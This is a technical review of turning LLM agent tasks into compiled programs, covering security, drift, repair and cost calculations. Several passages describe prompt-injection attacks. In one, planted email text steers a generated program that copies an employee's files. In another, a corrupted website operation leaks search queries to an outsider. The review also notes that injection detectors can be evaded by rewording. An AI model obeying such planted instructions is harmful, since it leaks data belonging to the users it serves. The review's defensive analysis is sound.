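Models from different companies also vary widely. On a shared benchmark covering coding and other agent tasks, Anthropic found that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. These tests measure whether a model follows planted instructions, so they are less informative about an agent that runs a poisoned test file because its user asked it to run the tests.

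### Code that runs before anyone reads it

When a developer generates a program once and reuses it, a planted flaw has to get past the tests, the security scanner and a human reader before it can do damage. A program generated for each request usually runs immediately, before anyone reads it.

If the generator has read untrusted text, running its output immediately can turn a prompt injection into code execution. Suppose an assistant reads a customer's email, writes a Python program to handle it, and runs the program with an employee's login. Instructions in the email could influence any line of that program, and a single run could copy every file the employee can open. A reactive agent is also vulnerable to injection, but it usually has to act through a fixed set of tools, and other software can check each call before it happens. Unrestricted Python can use anything on the machine that its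 permissions allow.

Baya also runs programs that nobody has reviewed, but its generator never reads the live site. An outsider therefore cannot influence the code as long as the interface's documentation and the error reports contain no malicious text.

| | Generator has read only trusted text | Generator has read untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
| Written once and reviewed | Ordinary flaws, which one repair can remove | A planted flaw could pass review and repeat in every run |
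| Written for each request and run immediately | Ordinary flaws, which can return in the next program | An outsider's text can become code that runs with the user's permissions |

Flaws are harder to fix when the model writes a new program every time, because a correction to one program doesn't carry over to the next. If the generated programs repeatedly fail to remove line breaks from log entries, a developer has to make the logging function they all use remove them.

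#### The interface as a target

Building a website interface by hand, as Chow and colleagues did for Baya, would be slow for thousands of sites. An agent could explore each site and write the operations itself, but they warn that the agent might encounter prompt injections. An injected instruction could then corrupt an operation that Baya later treats as trusted, which could affect every program that uses it.

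They suggest doing this work in a separate, isolated phase, using an account with as few permissions as possible. Tests would check the new operations' outputs and effects on the site. The operations could contact only approved addresses and would need a review before Baya could use them. Nobody has yet shown how well this works.

Blocking a program from contacting unapproved addresses seems especially useful because it can stop leaks that output tests miss. For example, a corrupted product search could pass such a test by returning the right products while also sending each query to an outsider.

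### How much the safeguards catch

#### Scanners and detectors

Trooskens and colleagues tested their code scanner on 20 flawed samples and 20 sound ones. It caught 15 of the flawed samples (75%) and raised no false alarms. Their headline figure of 87.5% is the accuracy over all 40 samples, which obscures that the scanner missed a quarter of the flawed ones. With so few flawed samples, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

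Scanners can do much worse on other code. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test of programs written by GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL, a widely used scanner, flagged 18% of the samples, while people found the weakness in 74%. If 13% of programs are insecure, a scanner that catches three quarters of them leaves about 3% of all programs insecure, and one that catches a quarter leaves about 10%.

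A scanner can also miss a common flaw because it has no rule for it. Trooskens and colleagues list database injection and exposed passwords among the flaws their scanner checks for, but not forged log entries, the weakness that nearly every model produced.

Trooskens and colleagues' prompt-injection detector caught 95.8% of attacks in a test of 30 inputs. Given the reported accuracy of 96.7%, this implies that it caught 23 of 24 attacks and correctly passed all six harmless inputs. With so few attacks, the result is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 79%, and attackers can reword their text until it passes. A third safeguard, which looks for leaks of the prompt in a model's output, caught only 12.5% in a simulation. Trooskens and colleagues attribute that result to how they ran the test.

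#### Sandboxes and least privilege

Some flaws will get through, so it helps to limit what a flawed program can do. In AUTO, Jaber and Jaber compile programs to WebAssembly, a code format that runs in a sandbox. A WebAssembly program can reach files, networks or other software only through imports, which are functions that the surrounding system provides. A program that only computes an answer has no imports. Each program comes with a list of declared capabilities, and AUTO refuses to load a program whose imports go beyond its list. Programs that need tools get a single import, which names and records every tool call and limits tool use.

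If a hostile document corrupted a ticket-sorting program of this kind, the program could put tickets in the wrong queue but couldn't send them to anyone. The sandbox doesn't check whether the program's answers are right, and it can't protect a user whose program has declared more access than it needs. It also doesn't stop a malicious package from running on the developer's machine during compilation.

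Least privilege, which means giving software only the permissions it needs, has to apply to the coding agent as well as the finished program. Nakibly and Babo recommend giving agents that read outsiders' bug reports no passwords and no write or command-line access they don't need. The same precautions would have stopped the attacks in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, because the malicious script needed both a secret to steal and a network connection to send it. A coding agent can usually work without either if the approved packages are already on its machine.

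#### Human and model review

People can review a 40-line function much more thoroughly than a whole application. A reviewer who has the specification can list the operations the program should need and look for any others. This should reveal an unexpected network connection, an unfamiliar package, or a query that includes a user's text directly.

Missing code is harder to notice. If a program lacks a line to remove line breaks, for example, nothing in the code marks the omission, so a reviewer needs a checklist for each risky operation. Reviewers can also easily overlook a package whose name is one letter away from a familiar one, or a value that somebody has deliberately disguised. They may also trust the model too much. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers using an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

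A second model can help find these flaws. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) notes that models increasingly find unknown flaws even in code that experts have already examined, and *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found that a model consistently spotted common flaws in a set of generated automation scripts. But models raise many false alarms. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, tested six frontier models on individual functions, and each wrongly flagged between 10% and 50% of the sound ones. A person has to investigate these warnings, which is manageable for one program that will run for months but impractical for programs that a model writes and runs within minutes.

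## Handling change after the program is fixed

A program can pass its tests and security review and still go wrong months later because of drift, a change in something it depends on. A model that reads every input can often handle such changes. If a supplier relabels the "Total" on its invoices as "Amount payable", a model will probably still find the right number. A program that searches for the word "Total" may stop with an error, or it may pick up the figure beside "Total before tax" and continue. The second outcome is worse because the error is silent and can affect every later invoice from that supplier.

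### Changes to inputs, interfaces and rules

| What changes | Example | How it usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Customers start reporting fraud, and the program has no such category | The program files the reports under an old category, without an error |
| Interface | A website renames its submit button | The program can't find the button and stops |
| Rules | An insurer lowers the BMI limit for a drug from 30 to 27 | Nothing happens, and the program keeps applying the old limit |

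Interface changes are usually the easiest to notice, but some cause no error. If a shop starts reporting prices in cents instead of dollars under the same field name, the program receives valid numbers that are a hundred times too large.

A rule change doesn't show up in the data. The same patients apply and the program makes the same decisions as before, but some of those decisions are now wrong. Calling a model for each decision wouldn't help unless somebody updated its prompt. A compiled program therefore mostly loses the ability to adapt to changes in inputs and interfaces.

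### A stream of 300 tickets

Jaber and Jaber tested whether their system, AUTO, could keep a ticket-sorting program up to date by itself. AUTO received 300 support tickets one at a time, and new categories appeared at three scheduled points, bringing the total to six. It handled each ticket as follows:

1. A guard compares the ticket with those already on record. If the ticket is similar enough, the compiled program answers it at almost no cost.
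2. Otherwise AUTO falls back to a model, returns the model's answer and records it.
3. After eight new distinct tickets, AUTO compiles a new version from the recordings. The new version replaces the old one only if it passes the same acceptance gate as the first.

To set the guard's threshold, AUTO measures how much each recorded ticket differs from the others. It then picks the threshold that would reject a chosen share of them, $\alpha$. A higher $\alpha$ makes the guard stricter and sends more tickets to the model. Jaber and Jaber ran the stream with three settings:

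| Setting | $\alpha$ | Fallback | Compiled answers | Compiled answers that differ from the intended label | Compilations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose guard | 0.1 | A general-purpose model | 272 | 133 (48.9%) | 1 | $0.0078 |
| Tight guard | 0.4 | A general-purpose model | 194 | 55 (28.4%) | 1, and 3 refused | $0.0334 |
| Tight guard, original agent | 0.4 | The agent that the program replaced | 253 | About 136 (53.8%) | 3 | $0.0028 |

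The loose guard let through many tickets from the new categories, and the program gave them old labels. It marked security problems as ordinary bugs 32 times. The system still looked healthy because it handled 272 of the 300 tickets without a model and raised no errors.

The tighter guard reduced the wrong answers to 55 and sent 106 tickets to the fallback model. That model didn't use the original agent's prompt and gave answers outside the permitted list of categories, so the gate rejected all three attempts to compile a new version. Rejecting them was right, but it meant that the same kinds of ticket kept going to the fallback model. The total cost was nearly twice the $0.0177 that Jaber and Jaber estimate for sending every ticket to the original agent.

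In the third setting, the fallback was the original agent with its own prompt, so its answers matched the permitted list. AUTO compiled its first version at the eighth ticket and a new version after each of the first two shifts. The third shift introduced fraud reports worded much like billing tickets. The guard let most of them through, so AUTO never collected the eight new texts it needed to compile again. AUTO therefore recompiled only twice, although the paper's conclusion counts the initial compilation and describes three recompilations in response to three shifts.

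#### Why the cheapest setting was wrong so often

The compiled program copied the original agent, which recognised only three of the six categories. The two agreed on 96.9% of the 128 compiled answers for which AUTO had a recording. The other 125 compiled answers were for texts that the agent had never answered, so some of the errors in them may come from the program rather than the agent.

Recompiling may have made the labels worse. With the tight guard and the general-purpose model, AUTO accepted no new version, so many unfamiliar tickets kept going to the fallback. In the third setting, AUTO recorded the agent's wrong labels for unfamiliar tickets. After the next compilation, the guard classified such tickets as familiar, and the program repeated the mistakes. Someone had to add the missing categories to the agent's prompt, because the recordings did not show that the categories existed.

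The savings are also less impressive than they look. The 300 tickets contain only 56 distinct texts, so a simple table of past answers would have needed 56 calls to the agent, costing about $0.0033 compared with AUTO's $0.0028. Jaber and Jaber designed the tickets and the shifts, and both work at RightNow AI, the company behind AUTO, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The experiment is better evidence of how such a loop can fail than of how much it would save on real traffic. Their code is public, and they say anyone can rerun all the tests for less than a dollar.

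### How a guard based on wording fails

AUTO's guard compares short sequences of text called trigrams. The same calculation is easier to follow with whole words. Let $A$ be the set of words in a recorded ticket and $B$ the set in a new one. Their similarity is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two tickets together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

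Suppose the only recorded ticket is "I was charged twice for my subscription this month", which belongs under billing, and the guard accepts any ticket whose similarity to it is at least 0.5.

| New ticket | Correct category | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your company took the payment two times" | Billing | 0 of 16 words, or 0 | The guard rejects it, and the model answers |
| "I was charged this month for a subscription I never bought" | Fraud | 7 of 12 words, or 0.58 | The guard admits it, and the program answers "billing" |

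Sending an input to the model unnecessarily adds one model call, but running the program on an input it can't handle gives a customer the wrong answer without any warning. Similarly, when El Yadouni and Li match requests to compiled workflows, a missed match means running the agent as before, while a false match may run the wrong procedure. They therefore recommend a cautious threshold for accepting a match. They haven't measured how accurate their matching is, even though one of their workflows requests money.

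Jaber and Jaber also tested their guard on five familiar and five unfamiliar inputs for a program that routes requests by policy, and it made no mistakes. For the ticket program, it admitted two of the five unfamiliar inputs with one similarity measure and three with another. They suggest comparing meanings instead of wording. The guard would then probably recognise the paraphrase about a double payment, but it might still admit the fraud report, because both customers are complaining about a subscription charge.

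### Switching to code after repeated matches

*SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that waits longer before it replaces the model. SkVM works with skills, which are files of instructions and sample code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. For example, a weather skill may contain a command for fetching current conditions. The model writes this command for every request, changing only the city.

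SkVM first predicts the fixed part of a command and marks the parts that vary, such as a city. It then lets the agent work as usual and compares the model's commands with the prediction. After several matches in a row, SkVM fills in the varying parts itself and stops calling the model for that step. If the code raises an exception or the task fails, SkVM goes back to using the model.

In one test, this cut PDF data extraction from 10–15 seconds to 0.2–0.6 seconds. A weather forecast skill never switched to code, because the model's commands didn't match the prediction in any of its eight runs. SkVM therefore kept calling the model, which saved no time but avoided running a command that might not have suited the request.

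The matches show that the model keeps writing code of the same form, but not that the code returns the right result. After the switch, the model also produces no new commands to compare. Suppose the weather service changes its default unit from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The program then reports 68 degrees in London without raising an exception, and the task appears to have succeeded. A request for the weather in Paris, Texas, could also return the weather in France if the code extracts only the first word of the place name. SkVM returns to the model only when a person or other software notices a failure, so such errors can continue indefinitely.

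### Recovery when an agent plans ahead

The measured difference between reactive agents and agents that commit to a plan is small, even though reactive agents should recover more easily from surprises. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) ran both types on all 812 WebArena tasks with GPT-4o-mini in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*.

| Measure | Step by step | Plan in advance |
|---|---|---|
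| Tasks completed | 38.4% | 36.3% |
| Recovery after leaving the route a person took | 36% | 31% |
| Steps of the person's route completed | 82% | 58% |
| Actions carried out as the agent intended | 82% | 89% |

The last row measures how precisely the agent carried out the actions it intended, not whether those actions were right. The agent that planned ahead was more precise, but its steps differed more from those a person would take. When a user asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport, its plan left out selecting travel on foot, because the model had written the plan before seeing that the map was set to another mode.

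These results are only limited evidence about compiled programs. The agent that planned ahead still called the model at every step, with the plan in its prompt, so it could change course. A compiled program can recover only through branches already in its code. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, and the success rates that Shahnovsky and Dror give for individual websites, all below 13%, are inconsistent with the overall rates they report.

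### How often automations break

Nobody seems to have measured how often compiled web programs break over months of ordinary use. In *Agentic Compilation*, Chundru (2026), who works for the automation company Selfotix, acknowledges that such studies are still needed.

The closest figure for how often generated programs need repair comes from *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a model write scrapers, programs that extract information from web pages, to answer 320 questions whose answers change over time, such as questions about recent temperatures. About 5% of the scrapers needed repair during the evaluation. A repair agent fixed every case the researchers observed, but these involved at most about 16 programs.

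The repair agent starts work only after a visible failure: an exception, an empty result or an obviously invalid answer. One of the published scrapers checks whether a Beijing theatre has a performance tomorrow by looking for dates on the theatre's calendar page. If it finds no match, it reports that there are no performances. If a redesign of the calendar stopped the scraper from finding any dates, it would probably give that same answer every day. A safer version would first confirm that it had found the calendar, and raise an error if it hadn't.

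Research on automated website tests gives a better idea of the causes. A test script finds each button or field with a locator, such as a label or a position in the page's code. A redesign can break the locator even though the button still works. *Erratum* (2021) cites earlier studies in which page changes of this kind caused 74% of test breakages. *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura and Mehboob, 2026) examined 359 software projects and reproduced 449 broken locators in the four with the most locator changes, so the number doesn't show what a typical project should expect.

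#### Models have trouble with changed pages too

*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests agents that reuse procedures learned earlier on the same website. It keeps the 355 tasks the same but changes the layout and code of the pages, or adds pop-ups that block the next click.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Learned procedures that failed when called |
|---|---|---|
| No added change | 41.0% | 9.8% |
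| Changed layout and page code | 35.2% | 16.7% |
| Blocking pop-ups | 18.7% | 27.6% |

Pop-ups cut these agents' success by more than half, even though all the agents could still call a model at run time. Two of the three methods with executable procedures used those procedures less than once per five tasks, so most of the drop probably came from the models' difficulty with the pages. The models tested included GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer ones may cope better. Still, developers can't assume that a fallback agent will handle a change just because it can see the page.

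### Detecting and repairing a broken step

When a program fails visibly, a fallback can work well. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* tested a fixed program that adds events to a calendar. On its own, the program failed whenever the submit button had a new name or a dialog blocked the page. With an agent ready to take over from the point of failure, the two together completed 11 of 12 tasks, while the agent alone completed 7. Four of the agent's five failures were due to interruptions in the model provider's service, so the result doesn't show that the combination is more reliable than the agent alone.

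The study shows that recovery can be cheap. In the seven successful recoveries, the program had already filled in all six fields, so the agent only had to finish the task. Each of these tasks cost about $0.001, compared with the usual $0.007 to $0.017 when the agent did the whole task. The study didn't test silent failures.

A program can also check the screen before every action. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes programs that do this and return control to an agent if the screen isn't as expected. These checks can miss errors. In Li's program for adding a phone contact, the check after typing the first name confirms only that the field for the last name is visible, so it would pass even if the first name were missing. Li reports that a program can press "Save" without creating a contact.

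Li addresses this by resetting the phone, running each new program from the beginning and storing it only if separate software confirms the result. This improved repeated runs by 1.75 to 2.6 tasks per benchmark. Outside a benchmark, the developer has to write that check, which might search the address book for the new contact. The program should repeat the check after every run, because a check before storage can't detect a later change. Li works at Pine AI, which may benefit from favourable results.

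Another precaution is to give the program several ways to find the same button. In *AppAgent-Claw* (2026), the program first tried matching a stored image. Switching the computer to dark mode reduced that method's success rate from 74.4% to zero, but the program fell back on other methods and kept working with almost no delay.

When a repair needs a model, it should change as little as possible. Chundru's design calls a model when a page element is missing, a run is interrupted or the output has the wrong format. The model then replaces the broken locator without changing the order of operations. But the design sends the changed page to the model, so text on the page could carry a prompt injection. Sending a restricted error report instead would avoid this. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (Dhulipala, 2026) describes a method that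 regenerates only the part of a script from the failed step onwards. It avoids going back past a submitted form, which reduces the risk of placing an order twice.

Automatic repair attempts also need a limit. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), which analysed 636 test runs from a large company's software, warns that a loop of automatic corrections may never reach a working version. After perhaps three failed attempts, the program should stop and alert a person.

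### A maintenance procedure

The procedure below assumes a program that runs regularly, such as one that sorts tickets. The sample sizes and limits are starting points.

1. Give each release a version number. Store the program with its specification, its tests, the guard's threshold, and the model and prompt that produced it. Log the version number, the input and the output of every run.
2. Make the program stop on a missing field, an unknown category or an unexpectedly empty result. It shouldn't replace a missing value with a default unless the specification says so.
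3. Every week, draw about 60 random inputs that the compiled program handled and give them to a strong model with an up-to-date prompt. Have a person check every disagreement and about ten of the agreements, since the model and the program can make the same mistake.
4. Set an expiry date. Before it arrives, somebody who knows the business has to confirm that the rules are still current. An insurance program might expire when the insurer next reviews its policy.
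5. Write down in advance which events will trigger a new compilation.
6. Test the new version on all the old cases that still apply and on recent cases that its writer hasn't seen. Run it alongside the old version for a few days before switching.
7. Keep the previous version ready so that the developer can restore it quickly.

If the program is wrong on 5% of its inputs, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one error, but it can easily miss rarer problems. It therefore helps to also check some inputs that the guard barely admitted and any user complaints.

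| Trigger | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The program can't find a field or button | Interface | Send the work to the fallback and repair that step |
| The share of inputs going to the fallback doubles | New kinds of input | Have people label some of them, then recompile |
| The error rate in the weekly sample exceeds the limit set at release | Inputs or interface | Send the affected inputs to the fallback, then recompile |
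| Somebody announces a new rule, or the expiry date passes | Rules | Revise the specification and the expected outputs, then recompile |

Before recompiling, people should label the new cases or at least check a sample of the fallback's answers. AUTO's third setting skipped this step, so each new version learned the agent's mistakes. When a rule changes, the developer also has to correct the old test cases, or a program that applies the new rule will fail them.

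Rollback is useful when the new version is faulty. SkVM restores the earlier version of a skill if a revision performs worse, and it starts each new attempt from the best version so far. In one test, SkVM added an overly long example file to a skill for drawing line charts. This lowered the skill's score, and SkVM needed three rounds of revision to fix the problem.

Restoring the old version doesn't help if the outside world has changed, because that version is out of date too. The developer then has to pause the program and send its work to the fallback. Neither step corrects the answers the program has already given. If the log records the version number and input of every run, the developer can find the affected cases, run them again and tell the people who relied on the wrong results.

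## Calculating when one-time generation pays

Compiling replaces a cost that recurs on every run with one that the developer pays in advance. The break-even count is the number of runs after which compiling has cost less than calling the model every time. Let $G$ be the cost of generating the program, $r$ the cost of one run with the model, and $c$ the cost of one run of the compiled program, including any narrow model calls. After $n$ runs, compiling has cost $G + cn$ and calling the model has cost $rn$. The two are equal when

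$$n^* = \frac{G}{r - c}$$

so the break-even count is the generation cost divided by the saving per run.

Trooskens and colleagues calculate the break-even point in tokens for their function-calling test. Generating a program took 9,600 tokens and a direct call to Claude Opus 4.5 took 552, while the finished program used none. Dividing 9,600 by 552 gives 17.4, so compiling uses fewer tokens in total from the 18th run onward. The program's median response time was 4.5 milliseconds, compared with 2,004 for the direct call. For a million requests a month, they estimate a total cost of $555 with compiled code and $22,000 with direct calls. Both totals include $500 for infrastructure.

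### Checking the function-calling figures

The break-even count of 17 assumes that one program handles every request, which the test doesn't show. Its 400 tasks are separate requests, and Trooskens and colleagues report 16 failures in 400 compilations, which implies one program per task. They also define consistency over 1,000 identical inputs. A program that only answers one repeated request saves no more than storing the first answer would. If each of the 400 tasks needs its own program, compiling takes 3.84 million tokens, about 17 times as many as calling the model directly.

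A company that often receives the same kind of request could use one program with parameters. But if the program needs a narrow model call to extract those parameters from the user's wording, it saves less. If each extraction uses 300 tokens, the break-even count rises from about 17 to about 38.

The prices in the monthly estimate are higher than the published ones. Trooskens and colleagues assume that Opus 4.5 costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, a news report on the model's release, lists the price as $5 and $25, a third of the previous model's. Anthropic now charges $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the recalculated monthly cost for the same number of tokens.

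| Price per million tokens (input / output) | Direct calls | Compiled code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 / $75, as assumed | $22,000 | $555 | 40 |
| $5 / $25, Opus 4.5 as published | $7,667 | $518 | 15 |
| $4 / $20, Opus 5.5 | $6,233 | $515 | 12 |

Compiling is still much cheaper at this volume if a small number of programs can handle the million requests. At the assumed prices, the $55 left after infrastructure costs would pay for 76 to 382 programs.

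Counting tokens can also mislead, because an output token costs five times as much as an input token. The monthly estimate implies that a direct call costs about 0.7 cents at the published price. Generating a program costs between 5 and 24 cents, depending on how many of the 9,600 tokens are output, so it breaks even on cost after 7 to 34 calls. Chow and colleagues found that the Python version of the web agent Baya cost slightly less per task than the version with JSON plans ($0.70 against $0.73), even though it used far more tokens.

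A developer who compares compiled code with uncached model calls may greatly overestimate the saving, because repeated input can be discounted. With Opus 4.5, cached input (text the model had recently processed) cost $0.50 per million tokens, plus a storage fee. A fixed prompt of 10,000 tokens cost 5 cents per call without caching and half a cent with it, before the storage fee.

### A measurement on new requests

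García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, because they ran each program on requests its writer hadn't seen. They used AppWorld, the simulator of everyday apps. A coding agent read the records of another agent's successful runs and wrote a workflow with three kinds of step: ordinary code, a model's choice from a list of options, and open-ended text from a model.

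One of the paper's examples is a user who asks every week to move the wake-up alarm half an hour later and turn off the others. Code can read the alarms, calculate the new time and make the changes. A model may have to work out which alarm the user means, because the wording varies.

García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled three families of tasks into workflows, which completed every new request at 1/98 of the agent's cost and 76 times its speed. Compiling took three to five minutes and paid for itself after 31 to 50 runs. Each run saved nearly the full cost of an agent run, so compiling must have cost about as much as 30 to 50 agent runs. Three families in a simulator are a small sample, but developers need this kind of measurement.

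The break-even count varies a lot between tasks. Agichtein and colleagues found that programs for grading search results became cheaper than a model judge at roughly 200 to 350 documents per topic. In Dong and Wang's tests, compiling cost more than calling the model on each row for some small database queries.

### Programs written for one request

Baya shows what happens when a user compiles a task that may never recur. Chow and colleagues measured these averages per task:

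| Agent | Cost | Time | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | $0.70 | 327 s | 77.8% |
| Reactive, with the same interface | $0.34 | 87 s | 66.7% |
| Reactive, browser only | $0.16 | 60 s | 55.1% |

For a single new task, Baya costs twice as much as the reactive agent with the same interface and takes almost four times as long. The cost gap narrows slightly when failed tasks are taken into account, to about $0.90 per completed task for Baya and $0.52 for the reactive agent. A user who wants Baya's protection against hijacking may consider the extra cost worthwhile.

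If the user could run the program again at no model cost, Baya would be cheaper than the reactive agent from the third run, when the reactive agent's total reaches $1.03. It would be cheaper than the browser-only agent from the fifth run.

However, Baya writes each program for one request. One published example updates a user's biography on a forum, and the new biography is a constant in the code, so running the program again would only save the same text. A reusable version would take the biography as an input and might have to handle cases that didn't come up in the original request, such as text that is too long. This extra work may partly explain why García-Carrasco and colleagues' workflows cost so much more to compile, relative to one agent run, than Baya's programs do.

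#### The cost of the interface

Baya's $0.70 leaves out the work of building the website interface by hand and maintaining it as the site changes. Nobody has measured this cost. It affects the comparison with the browser-only agent, but not the one with the reactive agent that uses the same interface. If an interface took 40 hours to build at $100 an hour, and each run saved 16 cents, it would take about 25,000 runs across all the programs that use the interface to recover the $4,000.

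A coding agent can avoid this expense by learning how the site works on its own. *Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, describes a Microsoft Research system in which a model explores a live website by writing and running browser scripts. A developer can package the final script as a command with parameters. On 300 tasks across 136 websites, producing a script cost $2.37 on average with GPT-5.4 and $6.09 with Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 86.7% of the tasks, so each successful script cost about $2.73.

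If a browser-only agent cost 16 cents per run on the same sites, a $2.73 script would pay for itself after about 17 runs. This estimate is rough because the 16-cent figure comes from other sites and other models. Webwright reads live pages while it writes code, so it lacks Baya's protection against planted text.

### Adding checks and errors

Generation is often the smallest part of the cost. People have to write the specification, label test cases and review the code. The program may also make more mistakes than the model it replaces, or send some inputs back to the model. A fuller formula is

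$$n^* = \frac{G + K}{q(r - c) - \Delta e \cdot L}$$

where

- $K$ is the cost of checking the program before release
- $q$ is the share of runs that the program handles without falling back to the model
- $\Delta e$ is the program's error rate minus the model's, over all runs
- $L$ is the average loss from one error.

If the denominator is zero or negative, compiling never breaks even. If the program makes fewer errors than the model, $\Delta e$ is negative and compiling breaks even sooner.

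The share $q$ can greatly change the break-even count. *Activity Frames* (2026) describes a system that turns recorded screen activity into routines that software can replay. Replaying a step saves about 99% of its model cost, but the system could safely replay a median of only 41.5% of steps. The overall saving is therefore about 41%, and the break-even count is about 2.4 times what it would be if every step could be replayed. These figures come from token counts and list prices, not actual bills.

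Errors can cancel the saving altogether. At Trooskens and colleagues' assumed prices, replacing a direct call saves 2.15 cents. If compiling adds one percentage point of errors and each error costs $5, the expected loss is 5 cents per run:

$$0.01 \times \$5 = \$0.05 > \$0.0215$$

Every run then loses 2.85 cents, so a larger volume increases the loss. The program saves money only if it adds less than 0.43 percentage points of errors. Even if the model never made a mistake, the program would have to pass about 700 tests without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. At the published price, where the saving is 0.7 cents, the limit is 0.14 points and the program would have to pass about 2,100 tests.

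The table adds these costs one at a time for a program that saves 0.7 cents per run. It assumes 24 cents for generation and ten hours of checking at $60 an hour.

| Costs included | Break-even count | Time at 1,000 runs a month | Time at 1 million runs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 34 | 1 day | 90 seconds |
| Generation and checking | 86,000 | 7 years | 3 days |
| The same, with 0.1 points more errors at $5 each | 300,000 | 25 years | 9 days |
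| The same, with 1 point more errors at $5 each | Never | Never | Never |

The company with a thousand runs a month spends only $7 a month on model calls, so it has little reason to compile just to save on them. Its error rate affects its costs far more than the price of tokens does.

When the model is cheap, even a very small loss per error can outweigh the savings. Jaber and Jaber report that AUTO cut the cost of sorting 300 tickets by a factor of 6.4, but this saved only 1.5 cents in total. Correcting one extra misrouted ticket would probably cost more than that in staff time.

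Checks after release also cost money. If someone paid $60 an hour spends half an hour a week reviewing a sample of the program's answers, the review costs $30 a week, and it takes the savings from about 4,300 runs to cover that. The calculation should include only the review time beyond what the model's answers would also need.

### How long a program has to last

One-time generation pays only if the program runs more times than the break-even count before a change breaks it. A user who asks to move an alarm once a week would need 31 to 50 weeks to recover García-Carrasco and colleagues' compile cost, and a new version of the app could break the workflow before then. A company that offers the workflow to a thousand such users could recover the cost within a day.

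If a program needs a repair every $D$ runs and each repair costs $R$, including new tests, compiling saves money in the long run only if the net saving per run is greater than $R/D$.

Suppose a website changes every three months and the program runs 200 times a month, giving 600 runs between repairs. If each repair takes an hour at $60, each run must save more than 10 cents to cover it. A program that replaces a 34-cent agent run would save enough, but one that replaces a 0.7-cent model call would not. Lu and colleagues warn that a library of scripts also needs ways to detect silent failures and remove scripts that no longer work. This work belongs in $R$ or in the cost of regular checks.

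### Falling model prices

Model prices are falling quickly, so the calculation changes during a program's life. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI research, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The decline slows from 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

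If generation were the only cost, falling model prices would leave the break-even count unchanged, because $G$ and $r$ would shrink together. But the costs of a person's time and of a wrong payment don't fall with model prices. In the example with $600 of checking, a 13-fold fall in model prices raises the break-even count from 86,000 to about 1.1 million. If the compiled program's error rate is also 0.1 percentage points higher, at $5 per error, compiling no longer pays at any volume.

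The saving also shrinks after the developer has paid for the program. Suppose the program replaces $V$ model runs a year, the saving per run starts at $s_0$, and it falls by a factor of $f$ each year. If the program costs almost nothing to run and lasts forever, its total saving is

$$\int_0^\infty V s_0 f^{-t}\,dt = \frac{V s_0}{\ln f}$$

With $f = 13$, this is 0.39 years of savings at today's prices, or just under five months' worth. A program that costs more than that to generate and check will never pay for itself. At 4.7-fold a year, the limit is about eight months' worth. The slower rate is probably the better guide for routine work such as sorting tickets, which models have been able to do for years.

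The calculation assumes that the user would otherwise keep switching to the cheapest model that does the job equally well. Every switch requires new tests, so many users will switch less often. Someone who always buys the latest Opus model has seen a much smaller price cut, from $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.5 to $4 for Opus 5.5, although the newer model is also more capable.

Trooskens and colleagues argue that falling prices don't weaken the case for compiling, because companies' use of models is growing faster than prices are falling. That may be true of a company's total spending on models, but a developer decides about one program at a time, and a single program's workload may grow much more slowly (the number of invoices a company receives, for example, is unlikely to grow 13-fold in a year).

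### When speed or repeatability decides

A response deadline can rule out model calls at any price. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, treat latency and cost as separate limits, so a workflow that responds too late is unacceptable even if it costs nothing. If a shop has to check a card payment for fraud within 100 milliseconds, it can't wait two seconds for a model. Deadlines are also harder to guarantee when response times vary more, and in Trooskens and colleagues' test they varied by 1,123 milliseconds for direct calls, compared with 10.5 for compiled code. When each call has to wait for the previous one, the delays add up, so five two-second calls take ten seconds.

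The time limit can also rule out compiling. A user waiting for the answer to a new request may not accept Baya's five and a half minutes, but a developer can compile a recurring task overnight.

Repeatability can be the deciding factor when someone must be able to reproduce a result, as an insurer might when a patient appeals a denial. Trooskens and colleagues measured 100% reproducibility for compiled code and 95% for direct model calls at temperature zero. If a workflow makes five such calls and they vary independently, all five repeat only about 77% of the time.

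The insurer can also meet this requirement without compiling. If it only needs to show what the model answered, it can store the input and the reply. If it has to get the same result again, it can run an open-weight model with repeatable output, but the hardware cost then becomes part of $r$.
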